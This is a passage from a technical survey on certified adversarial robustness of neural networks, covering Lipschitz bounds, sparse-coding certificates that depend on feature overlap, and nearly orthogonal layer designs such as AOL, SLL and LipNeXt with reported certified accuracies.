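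Newer methods get tighter local bounds from the same information. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes, layer by layer, the range of slopes each activation can take within the ball, then uses these ranges in a sequence of small semidefinite programs, which are convex optimisation problems over matrices. Computation time grows only linearly with depth. The method gives a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant, and in the paper's experiments this bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at the centre as the ball shrank. For very small balls, that norm is therefore a close estimate of the constant, but certifying robustness still requires the bound.

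Their method can also bound the effect of selected inputs on selected outputs. A certificate for a single off-diagonal entry would need this kind of bound, proven over a whole region, on how strongly one feature changes the reading of another. In principle, the method also works for feature directions that are not single neurons, because one can multiply those directions into the first and last weight matrices. Xu and Sivaranjani propose this option for control systems whose outputs represent separate physical quantities, not for features in superposition.

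### Bounds along class differences

A prediction changes when one score overtakes another, so the relevant gradient is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. For the 45° rotation, this difference has length 1.41, the same as for the identity matrix, so the off-diagonal entries do not weaken the certificate. Brau and colleagues describe an ideal case, the signed distance classifier, whose score difference has a gradient of length exactly 1. The certificate then equals the true distance to the decision boundary. This condition restricts the gradient's length but not how its entries are arranged.

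*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, the 2023 work that gives each pair of classes its own constant, also contains a better way of bounding that constant. It uses the fact that

ReLU(y) = ½y + ½|y|

The first half is linear, so it can be merged with the weight matrices on either side. For two layers with weights W₀ and W₁, this gives

L ≤ ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖ ‖W₀‖

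which is never larger than the plain product. For the earlier pair of layers that undo each other's doubling and halving, now with a ReLU in between, it lowers the bound from 4 to 2.5, while the true constant is still 1.

The matrix W₁W₀ contains the inner products between the directions that the second layer reads and the directions in which the first layer writes. It is the interference table of a linear bottleneck, but here it appears in a valid bound for a non-linear network. Overlaps with opposite signs can cancel, but the second term ignores signs, which limits how much cancellation can tighten the bound.

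For networks trained with this method, the study compared the average bound on the rate at which the gap between two scores can change:

| Bound | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain product, √2·L | 139.8 | 2,057 |
| Plain product, separate constant per pair | 93.5 | 313.6 |
| Improved bound, √2·L | 23.4 | 60.4 |
| Improved bound, separate constant per pair | 11.3 | 9.5 |

Separate constants for each pair tightened the improved bound by a further factor of 2.1 on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The better treatment of the layers gave larger gains, with factors of 6 and 34 respectively. These results are again historical, as are the certified accuracies of 63.4% on MNIST's handwritten digits for changes up to 1.58 and 64.2% on CIFAR-10 for changes up to 36/255. On Tiny-ImageNet the method reached 18.0%, below the 23.4% of Huang and colleagues.

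### Bounding how fast the Jacobian changes

The Jacobian at a single input can enter a proof if there is also a limit on how quickly it changes nearby. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a certificate of this kind. Let M be the gap between the predicted class and a rival, g the length of that gap's gradient at x, and C an upper bound on the gradient's own Lipschitz constant. A change of length r can reduce the gap by at most gr + ½Cr². Setting this equal to M and solving for r gives the certified radius against that rival:

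r = (−g + √(g² + 2CM)) / C

With M = 1, g = 1 and C = 2, the curvature certificate gives a radius of 0.618. If the best available Lipschitz constant for the gap is 2, the ordinary certificate gives 0.5. The curvature certificate gives a larger radius when C is below 4, but at C = 10 it gives only 0.36.

This is the most direct use of measured Jacobian entries, since g comes from the two relevant rows at the input. It doesn't work for ReLU networks, whose slopes jump, as in the example where the slope went from 0 to −1000 at x = 0.01. It also needs a good value of C, which Entesari and colleagues bound layer by layer. Each layer's contribution includes the square of a Lipschitz constant for all the layers before it, so a loose constant weakens this certificate even more than the ordinary one.

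In their CIFAR-10 experiments, also now historical, a convolutional network trained with a penalty on C reached 49.5% certified robust accuracy at 36/255, compared with 36.3% for the 2023 method. The figure in the 2023 study was much higher, at 64.2%, so the comparison supports an advantage only within their own set-up.

The same formula with the sign of the curvature term reversed can prove that an attack exists. For one network, Entesari and colleagues certified robustness for 47.2% of test images and used attack proofs to show that the true figure was at most 49.7%. Ordinary attacks reduced accuracy to 48.5%, so the true figure lies between 47.2% and 48.5%, and a better certificate could add at most 1.3 percentage points for this network.

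### Making the cheap bound tight

The methods so far improve the bound. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the plain product of the layer norms and adds it, multiplied by a small weight, to the training loss. Training then favors networks that fit the data and have a small product.

They trace the looseness of the product bound to three causes. Units that never switch on still contribute their full weights to the product. Badly conditioned matrices, which stretch some directions much more than others, can cancel each other across layers. The third cause is the offsets, which determine which units are active together. Kuang and colleagues construct a network with d ReLUs whose product bound is d. The true constant is 1 with one set of offsets and grows in proportion to d with another. No bound that ignores the offsets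 can distinguish the two cases, and the same limit applies to any certificate based only on the Gram matrix.

For deep linear networks that have to reproduce their input, the product provably reaches its minimum of 1 exactly when every weight matrix stretches all directions equally. Such matrices are scaled rotations or reflections, which can have large off-diagonal entries, so this optimum does not favour a diagonal Jacobian in any particular layer.

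In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 128 units classified MNIST digits. The penalty reduced the product bound from 187 to 5.69. A search for steep places found a slope of 5.18, so the true constant lies between 5.18 and 5.69. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 98.3% to 98.6%. The table adds two variants and gives both accuracies for changes of length 0.5.

| Training | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Accuracy under attack | Certified robust accuracy |
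|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 187 | 59.0 | 87.0% | 0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 36.0 | 18.1 | 92.5% | 0% |
| Product penalty | 5.69 | 5.18 | 95.1% | 68.4% |
| Product penalty, absolute-value activation | 5.00 | 4.91 | 92.9% | 78.2% |

The first three networks used paired cosine and sine activations. Penalising the squared weights removed a good part of the damage from attacks but gave no certified accuracy at this size. Of the two networks with the product penalty, the one that resisted attacks better had the lower certified accuracy. Huang and colleagues found a more extreme case. When they computed the spectral norms too crudely during training, accuracy under attack was 69.0%, compared with 64.8% for their properly trained network, but certified accuracy was 0.5% instead of 54.3%.

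Even with an accurate Lipschitz constant, the certificate can cover far fewer images than survive the attacks. For the network with constant 5.69, it covers 68.4% of images, while the attacks leave 95.1% correctly classified. The product bound overstates the constant by at most 10%, which can explain only a small part of this difference. Some of the uncertified images that survive may be vulnerable to better attacks. Others are probably robust but uncertified, because a single global constant applies the steepest slope found anywhere to every image and every pair of classes. Local and pairwise bounds can certify more of these.

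The result also depends on the norm. When Kuang and colleagues penalised the corresponding product for attacks that may alter every pixel by up to ε, the bound fell from about 36,000 to 150 but was still more than three times the steepest slope found. At ε = 1/32, certified accuracy was about 19%, while accuracy under attack was 97%. All their experiments used small networks on simple data, and it is not yet known whether the product becomes equally tight in large networks.

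### Penalties on the Jacobian itself

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) penalised the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, at the training inputs. Averaged over attacked inputs, this norm was 0.055 with the penalty and 0.143 with adversarial training. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a low value limits sensitivity at the inputs where it is measured. The study tested its networks with attacks but did not bound the Jacobian between those inputs.

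*Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) shows that a loss with a Jacobian penalty is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack. The argument uses a first-order approximation of the loss around each input. A ReLU that switches on inside the perturbation ball can make that approximation wrong by any amount, so the result motivates the penalty but does not certify a network trained with it.

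Kuang and colleagues compared their network with one that Xu and Sivaranjani had trained on MNIST using a Jacobian penalty. The two networks' accuracy under attack differed by no more than about one percentage point. In a ball of radius 1/256, the local bound for the network with the Jacobian penalty was about as large as the other network's global bound of 5.69. At radius ½, the local bound was about ten times that global bound. The Jacobian penalty may have made the network just as robust, but much less of that robustness was provable at the larger radius.

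None of these studies penalises only the off-diagonal entries. Such a penalty would need a feature basis, and in that basis it would penalise the 45° rotation but not diag(10, 10). It would also have to limit the diagonal entries, as penalties that push WᵀW towards the identity matrix do for a single layer's weights.

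## Certificates for sparse codes that depend on feature overlap

In the certificates described so far, feature overlap affects the radius through a bound on how much a layer amplifies its input. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) proved a certificate whose radius includes the overlaps as an explicit factor. It applies to a classifier that first describes the input with a few features from a dictionary and then classifies that description.

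### The Lasso encoder

The dictionary is a matrix D with p columns of length 1 in d dimensions. Each column, or atom, is the direction of one feature. For an input x, the encoder finds the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how badly the weighted sum Dz reproduces the input. The second term, λ times the sum of the absolute values in z, penalises every nonzero entry, so most entries of the best code are exactly zero. Statisticians call this minimisation problem the Lasso. A linear classifier then computes a score w_jᵀz for each class j.

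This encoder handles interference differently from a layer that projects the input onto each direction separately. For the three spokes and the input x = v₁, the projections were 1, −½ and −½, while the Lasso code with λ = 0.2 is 0.8, 0 and 0. The last two entries are zero because the first feature already accounts for the input. The only error is that λ shrinks the first entry by 0.2.

### The encoder gap

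Let u = x − Dz be the part of the input x that the code z does not reconstruct. At the best code, |D_iᵀu| equals λ for every active feature and is at most λ for every inactive one. The difference λ − |D_iᵀu| therefore measures how far feature i is from becoming active. The encoder gap τ_s, which Sulam and colleagues took from earlier work by Mehta and Gray, is the (s+1)th smallest of these p differences. If τ_s is positive, at least p − s features are inactive and each is at least τ_s from becoming active.

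For the spokes, the differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so τ₁ = 0.1. A larger s leaves out more of the features that are closest to switching on, so the gap never shrinks as s increases. Computing the gap for any input requires no assumptions about how the data were generated.

### Restricted isometry and the Babel function

A certificate also has to bound how far the code can move. If two feature directions are almost parallel, shifting activity from one to the other barely changes Dz, so a small input change can cause a large change in the code. For two active features with an overlap of 0.9, an input change of length ε can move the code by up to ε/√(1 − 0.9), or about 3.2ε.

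The restricted isometry constant η_s extends this to groups of s features. It is the smallest number for which

(1 − η_s)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + η_s)‖z‖²

holds for every z with at most s nonzero entries. Equivalently, for any group S of s features, all eigenvalues of G_S, the part of the Gram matrix for that group, lie within η_s of 1. The earlier certificates needed the largest eigenvalue because a layer multiplies by the feature directions. This one needs the smallest, because the Lasso encoder in effect undoes that multiplication.

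Computing η_s is generally intractable, since it covers every possible group. The Babel function μ_(s) gives a computable substitute. It is the largest total overlap, in absolute value, between one feature and any s others. The row-sum argument used earlier for the Lipschitz constant then gives

η_s ≤ μ_(s−1) ≤ (s − 1)μ

where μ is the mutual coherence. The Babel function is the better bound when only a few pairs overlap strongly. If one pair overlaps by 0.9 and all others by 0.01, (s − 1)μ exceeds 1 from s = 3, while μ_(s−1) stays below 1 up to s = 11.

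### The certified radius

Let ρ be the margin and c_W the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. Theorem 5.1 of Sulam and colleagues guarantees the prediction for every input change no longer than

min{ τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c_W }

Their Corollary 5.3 replaces η_s by μ_(s−1), which makes the radius computable:

radius = min{ τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − μ_(s−1))/c_W }

The proof has three steps:

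1. An input change of length ν moves the reconstruction Dz by at most ν.
2. The unexplained part u therefore moves by at most 2ν, and so does its inner product with any feature direction. If τ_s is larger than 2ν, the p − s features counted by the gap stay off.
3. The old and new codes then differ in at most s entries, so the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − η_s). The gap between two scores closes by at most c_W times that amount.

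The minimum has two terms because the guarantee can fail in two ways. Beyond τ_s/2, a feature outside the group of s might switch on, and the proof no longer bounds how much the code changes. Beyond the second term, the group is still the same, but the change in the code may exceed what the margin allows.

The formula holds for every s, so one can take the s that gives the largest radius. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the five smallest differences λ − |D_iᵀu| are 0, 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18. Let the coherence be 0.3, the margin 0.2 and c_W = 1. Using (s − 1)μ for the overlap gives:

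| s | First term | Second term | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.167 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.126 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.063 |

At s = 2 a nearly active feature limits the radius, and at s = 4 the overlaps do.

A slightly more careful argument gives a stronger certificate. The vector u is the closest point to x in the convex set of vectors whose inner products with all the feature directions lie between −λ and λ. Moving x by ν moves this closest point by at most ν, so the first term can be τ_s instead of τ_s/2. In the second term, 1 − η_s allows for the worst group of s features in the dictionary. Only one known group can be active near a given input, so the smallest eigenvalue of its G_S can replace 1 − η_s. This eigenvalue is easy to compute and at least as large.

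### What the overlaps cost in the tests

For a synthetic test, Sulam and colleagues used a dictionary of 120 features in 100 dimensions with a coherence of 0.054, not far above the minimum of about 0.041 for that size. With the bound (s − 1)μ, the overlap factor is √(1 − 4 × 0.054) = 0.89 at s = 5 and 0.72 at s = 10. It falls to 0.49 at s = 15, which roughly halves the second term, and to 0.17 at s = 19. From s = 20 the quantity under the root is negative, so the bound provides no certificate.

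Even when a dictionary has very low coherence, this bound works only for fairly small groups. The limit at 20 arises partly because the bound assumes that every pair in the group overlaps by the full 0.054 and that all the signs combine in the worst way. Using the Babel function removes the first assumption, and using the eigenvalues of G_S removes both.

The researchers generated sparse inputs from this dictionary, discarded those with a margin below 0.05, and attacked the rest with projected gradient descent, a standard multi-step attack. Attacks no larger than the smallest certified radius changed no labels, as the theorem requires. The bound was somewhat loose, since accuracy also held under some attacks larger than that radius.

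They then trained dictionaries of 256 features on MNIST, one with λ = 0.2 and one with λ = 0.3, using a penalty that pushes DᵀD towards the identity matrix. On 200 test images, certified robust accuracy was comparable to that of randomized smoothing. Smoothing needs a separate version of the classifier for each noise level, and its certificates had a failure probability of 0.01%. The sparse-coding certificate is deterministic and takes little computation, but it requires an exact Lasso solution. During training, 25 steps of an iterative solver were enough. For certification, the researchers used the solver only to find the active features, then computed the values of those features exactly.

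The MNIST test says little about superposition. At the usual 784 pixels, 256 directions can all be perpendicular, and the penalty favoured that.

The theorem can never certify a radius above λ/2, because no difference λ − |D_iᵀu| can exceed λ. This limit is 0.1 for one model and 0.15 for the other. The analysis assumes inputs of length at most 1, so these radii cannot safely be compared with the MNIST radii in earlier sections. A larger λ raises the limit but also makes the codes coarser and can reduce accuracy. The sharper argument above would double the limit to λ.

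This limit need not apply without superposition. If the feature directions are linearly independent, the smallest eigenvalue of the full Gram matrix is positive, so S can be the whole dictionary and no feature has to stay inactive. With more features than dimensions, the directions are always dependent and that eigenvalue is zero, so a proof of this kind has to show that some features stay inactive.

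### One pass or an exact solution

The overlap factor goes back to Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*. They assumed that every unaltered input is exactly a sum of at most k dictionary features, and that the correct label depends linearly on the strengths of those features. For an ideal encoder that finds the sparsest code consistent with the altered input, and for two classes, their condition rearranges to

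ε < ρ√(1 − (2k − 1)μ) / (2‖w‖)

Here w is the classifier's weight vector and ρ is the smallest margin in the data. The formula has the same form as the later one but depends on a model of the data that is hard to verify for real images. Sulam and colleagues replaced that assumption with the encoder gap, which they could measure.

Romano and colleagues also compared two practical encoders. One is the Lasso, which they call by its older name, basis pursuit. The other computes Dᵀx once, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU, which makes it an ordinary network layer. The bound for this one-pass encoder subtracts interference from the radius. Their synthetic test used four active features with strengths between 1 and 2, a margin of 1 and a weight vector of length 1. With these values, the one-pass bound is 0.25 − 7μ, where μ is the coherence, and it reaches zero at μ = 0.036. The Lasso bound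 is 1/30, or 0.033, for any coherence up to 0.09.

With 150 features in 100 dimensions, the one-pass bound was necessarily zero, because that many directions have a coherence of at least 0.058. The Lasso classifier was also clearly more robust under attack than the one-pass classifier with this dictionary. With 40 features in 100 dimensions and very low coherence, the two encoders performed almost equally well.

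On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks that approximated the Lasso in their first layers resisted a single-step gradient attack better than ordinary feed-forward networks. The theory doesn't cover these results, since each network learned its own dictionary and nobody knows the true features of the images.

### Overlap across a whole network

When Lasso encoders are stacked, errors in one layer carry over into the next, as Romano and colleagues acknowledged. In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) instead inferred the activations of all layers together, a method they call deep pursuit. They wrote the network as one large Lasso problem whose dictionary has each layer's weights in blocks along the diagonal and further blocks that link the layers.

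The last two of them had already proposed measuring overlap in this combined dictionary. The deep pursuit study describes the deep frame potential as the average absolute overlap between the dictionary's columns. The deep mutual coherence is the largest absolute overlap. Extra layers and skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer, lower the minimum possible coherence.

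On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit with skip connections withstood a single-step attack better than layer-by-layer inference. Running it for more iterations lowered the deep frame potential and improved accuracy under attack. Cazenavette and colleagues concluded that deep frame potential and coherence both predict robustness well, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a small family of networks and one weak attack. Coherence was also the less stable measure. In their feed-forward comparison, skip connections usually improved robustness, but at two depths the plain networks were more robust.

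The study also provided no certificate. Its networks ran for a fixed number of iterations with learned step sizes, and their reconstruction error rose over the last few iterations. They therefore did not solve the Lasso problem exactly, so the guarantees for exact solutions do not apply. The study links overlap to attack vulnerability but does not show whether a low deep frame potential is associated with a large certified radius.

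### From the Lasso to ReLU layers

Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, generalised the certificate to any encoder that keeps some of its outputs at zero near a given input. The earlier theorem is a special case. If the chosen outputs stay at zero within a distance r, and the encoder's Lipschitz constant within that distance is at most ℓ, the certified radius is

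min{ r, ρ/(2‖A‖ℓ) }

where A is the matrix of class weights. For a ReLU layer with rows w_i and offsets b_i, both quantities are simple. A unit that is off stays off until the input has moved by |w_iᵀx + b_i|/‖w_i‖, so r is the smallest such distance among the chosen units. The constant ℓ is at most the spectral norm of the remaining rows.

Huang and colleagues also delete such units, but they fix the size of the ball in advance. Muthukumar and Sulam instead search for the choice of units that certifies the most, so they can count a nearly active unit as active rather than accept a tiny r. In small networks, the resulting constant was typically two to three times smaller than the global one.

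Overlap also bounds ℓ. If s rows of length 1 remain, ℓ is at most √(1 + μ_(s−1)). Muthukumar and Sulam use a version called the reduced Babel function, which also allows for inputs to the layer that are zero. One can compute it once per layer and reuse it for every input.

### Sparse autoencoders

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder usually makes a single pass instead of solving a Lasso problem. Its codes need not satisfy the conditions that define the encoder gap, so Theorem 5.1 does not apply to them. Many such dictionaries would defeat its overlap factor anyway. If 50 features can be active near an input, the coherence formula requires a coherence below about 0.02, and a learned dictionary can contain near-duplicates with overlaps close to 1. (Errors in estimating the dictionary add a separate problem.)

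If the encoder is a ReLU layer, the certificate of Muthukumar and Sulam does apply, and near-duplicate features weaken it much less than they weaken a Lasso encoder's certificate. For two active features that overlap by 0.9, the Lasso code can move by 3.2 times the length of the input change, but the ReLU code by at most √1.9, or 1.4 times. The Lasso encoder has to divide the activity between the two features, and that division can change abruptly, whereas a ReLU layer computes each feature separately, so the two can rise and fall together. Even if 50 possibly active features all overlapped by 0.9, ℓ would be at most 6.7. These overlaps are between the rows of the encoder, but researchers usually measure coherence on the decoder's dictionary, and training need not make the two agree.

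Other sparse autoencoders keep only the k largest readings and set the rest to zero. Such an encoder has no finite Lipschitz constant, because a feature's output drops abruptly to zero when another overtakes it. A local certificate is still possible. If features i and j have encoder rows w_i and w_j, the activations must move by at least the difference between the two readings divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖ before the readings can swap order. The smallest such distance, over all pairs with one feature kept and the other dropped, is a radius within which the same k features stay active. A strong positive overlap between two features makes ‖w_i − w_j‖ small, which increases the distance for that pair, provided their readings are not almost equal.

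All these radii apply to changes in the autoencoder's input activations. Getting a radius for the model's input requires dividing by a Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers, and in a transformer such bounds exist only locally. The model also computes its output from the original activations, not from the autoencoder's code. A certificate for the code would therefore cover a classifier or monitor that uses the code, but it would not show that the model's output stays the same.

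## Certified networks built from nearly orthogonal layers

Extending a sparse-coding certificate to the input of a whole network requires a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers, and in most trained networks that bound is too large to be useful. Researchers who want practical certificates therefore usually build each layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network's constant is then also at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2.

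Most of these designs control WᵀW, the matrix of inner products between the columns of a weight matrix W. Column i is the direction in which the layer's output moves when input coordinate i increases, so these inner products measure interference between input coordinates. They measure interference between features only if each coordinate represents one feature, which is rare in trained networks.

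### The Parseval penalty

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, proposed adding a penalty for each hidden layer to the training loss:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The penalty grows with the squared overlaps between columns and with the deviation of each column's squared length from 1. Both parts are necessary, because limiting the lengths alone does not control the spectral norm. For example, a matrix with a hundred identical columns of length 1 has a spectral norm of 10.

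Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would take too long, so Cisse and colleagues made a single correction instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes each singular value σ, the factor by which W stretches a particular direction, to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values between 0 and 1 rise towards 1. With β = ½, repeated updates take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a classical algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal, stopped early. On CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003, so each correction was tiny and ordinary training kept moving the weights away from orthogonality. The singular values ended up close to 1, but they were not guaranteed to stay at or below 1.

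If W has more columns than rows, its columns cannot all be perpendicular and the penalty cannot reach zero. It is smallest for every matrix with WWᵀ = I, called a Parseval tight frame, however large the overlaps between columns. The three spokes satisfy this condition once their lengths shrink to 0.816. So does a matrix with two perpendicular columns of length 1 and a third column of zeros. In both cases ‖WᵀW − I‖² equals 1, so the penalty is the same whether the layer stores three features in superposition or drops one of them.

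Cisse and colleagues computed no certificates and tested their networks only with a single-step attack. When the attack changed an image by 1% of its Euclidean length, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 55.4% with their full method and 44.6% without it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81.8% with the full method and 76.6% without it, but adversarial training without the penalty reached 86.8%.

### Rescaling by the overlaps

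The almost-orthogonal layer (AOL) of Prach and Lampert replaces the penalty with a guarantee. Training can choose any matrix P, but the layer uses W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

D_ii = 1/√(Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)

This divides each column of P by the square root of its absolute row sum in PᵀP. The proof takes any vector v, sets w = Dv and applies the row-sum bound:

‖PDv‖² = wᵀPᵀPw ≤ Σ_i (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij) w_i² = Σ_i v_i² = ‖v‖²

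The row sums cancel in the last step because w_i² is v_i² divided by row sum i. The layer therefore never lengthens a vector.

For the three spokes, each row sum is 2, so AOL divides every column by √2. This reduces the spectral norm from √1.5 to √0.75, or 0.866, which is 13% below the allowed maximum of 1. Ten layers with the same loss would shrink a signal, and the margin with it, to 24% of its possible size, while the certificate would still have to use L = 1.

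Only perpendicular columns preserve the length of every input direction after rescaling. Overlapping columns shrink some directions even when the norm is exactly 1. For example, two unit columns with an overlap of ½ have row sums of 1.5. After rescaling, the input direction they stretch most keeps its length, but the perpendicular direction shrinks to 0.58 of its length.

This favors such columns during training, because a matrix with large overlaps produces a smaller range of outputs, which makes wide margins and a low loss harder to achieve. Prach and Lampert also started training from matrices for which the bound was exact. In a trained convolutional layer, they computed JᵀJ, the overlap table for the columns of its Jacobian. Most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others were close to 0, although a few overlaps were clearly visible.

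### One condition for several layers

*A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) showed that several of these methods are based on the same inequality. If T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalue, then the layer WT^(−1/2)x + b has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Setting every diagonal entry of T to ‖W‖² gives spectral normalisation, which divides the weights by their spectral norm. Setting each entry to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WᵀW gives AOL. Any orthogonal matrix W satisfies the condition with T = I.

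The same T also gives a second kind of layer:

h(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

If W is a single column of length 1, with T = 1, this layer reflects the input and preserves all distances while the unit is active. The layer loses this property when columns overlap. For the three spokes with b = 0, the row sums give T = 2I. Near x = v₁ only the first unit is active, so the output is x − v₁(v₁ᵀx). This removes the input's component along v₁, the direction that the active unit detects. The Lipschitz bound still holds, but changes in that feature no longer reach the next layer.

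Araujo and colleagues' version, SLL, multiplies each overlap |WᵀW|_ij by a learned ratio q_j/q_i before adding up row i, so training can lower one row sum while raising another. This cannot help with the spokes, because at least one of their three row sums is always 2 or more.

The first SLL results were wrong because the code, to avoid division by zero, divided by q_i + 10⁻⁶ instead of q_i. If a learned q_i is about 10⁻⁶, this halves the corresponding entry of T, and the inequality can fail. After another group reported the problem, Araujo and colleagues published corrected figures. On CIFAR-10, certified robust accuracy fell from 65.8% to 64.8% at a radius of 36/255, from 51.3% to 47.1% at 108/255 and from 27.3% to 20.6% at 1. The corrected SLL no longer beat AOL at 108/255.

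### Why orthogonality helps a deep network

To certify a single finished layer, one can compute its spectral norm directly and divide the weights by it, without using the overlaps. For the three spokes, this would leave no slack in the bound. During training, however, a closed formula such as the row sum is convenient because it takes little computation, never underestimates the norm, and lets gradients pass through it at every step.

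The larger benefit appears when layers are stacked, because the product bound is loose whenever successive layers have their largest gain in different directions. Prach and Lampert add that in a stack of layers with norm 1, this mismatch shrinks the signal in the forward pass and the gradients in the backward pass.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, illustrated the loss with a linear target, y = 50x. A network with perfect control of its Lipschitz constant could fit this line with a bound of 50, but a network with spectral normalisation in each layer needed a bound of about 100.

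An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 at any depth. Between these layers, certified networks often use MaxMin or the absolute value as the activation function because both also preserve length, whereas ReLU discards negative values.

### Exactly orthogonal layers

Unlike AOL, several methods map free parameters θ to an exactly orthogonal matrix. The table reproduces four of these maps from Brau and colleagues.

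| Method | Orthogonal matrix |
|---|---|
| SOC | exp(θ − θᵀ) |
| Cayley | (I − θ + θᵀ)(I + θ − θᵀ)⁻¹ |
| LOT | θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ |

The first two start from θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed. In two dimensions, a single number determines such a matrix, and its exponential is the rotation whose angle is that number. LOT uses the overlaps most directly, since it multiplies θ by the inverse square root of θ's Gram matrix. The BRO map is a reflection built from a θ with fewer columns than rows.

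All of these maps add work to every training step, and for convolutions several of them require a Fourier transform. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoided the maps by training the orthogonal matrix itself:

1. Remove the part of the gradient that would destroy orthogonality.
2. Turn the rest into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, and multiply the weights by exp(A), which is a rotation.
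3. If A is very small, use I + A + ½A² instead of the full exponential.
4. Once per pass through the training data, reset the weights to the nearest orthogonal matrix.

The shortcut in step 3 stretches the weights slightly. One update at the size limit that Hu and colleagues set for the shortcut can raise the spectral norm by about two parts in ten million. Ten thousand such updates could raise it by a total of 0.2%, and step 4 removes this drift.

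Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore contains no learned convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices before and after the shift.

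### Certified accuracy from AOL to LipNeXt

The usual test radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, for pixel values between 0 and 1. These radii are small. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by about two thirds of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale.

The largest AOL network that Prach and Lampert published in 2022 had a certified accuracy of 64.0% on CIFAR-10 test images at the smallest of these radii. It classified 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinary convolutional network classified 83.4% of them correctly but had a certified accuracy of zero. The next table compares AOL with later networks trained without extra images. BRONet, from 2025, uses the BRO map.

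| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL, corrected | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

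AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255, but the training loss may explain this better than the layer does. Prach and Lampert could trade accuracy on unaltered images for robustness at larger radii by changing the margin in their loss. For their smallest network, increasing a small margin sixteenfold lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8% to 70.4% and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 3.3% to 47.9%.

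The amount of training data also matters more than the exact construction of the layers. Hu and colleagues list seven earlier networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with additional images from a generative model. They include SLL, several exactly orthogonal designs and a network that only penalises its Lipschitz bound. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, all seven reached a certified accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3%. The extra images raised BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%, a gain four times as large as the range across the seven networks. So exact orthogonality makes little difference at this size once every method trains on the same data. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, also trained with generated images, reached 81.7% at 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. It classified 92.7% of unaltered images correctly.

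LipNeXt's main advance is its size on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii, without generated images:

| Parameters | Target radius | Unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

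At radius 1, the best earlier network in the comparison certified 14.2%. LipNeXt's lead is much narrower at radius 36/255, where it beat BRONet's 40.7% by half a percentage point. LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as BRONet, which has 86 million, but it was trained without the generated images that BRONet used.

The researchers also varied width and depth on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. At a depth of 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and accuracy was still rising at the largest width. At a width of 2,048 channels, increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers did not raise it further.

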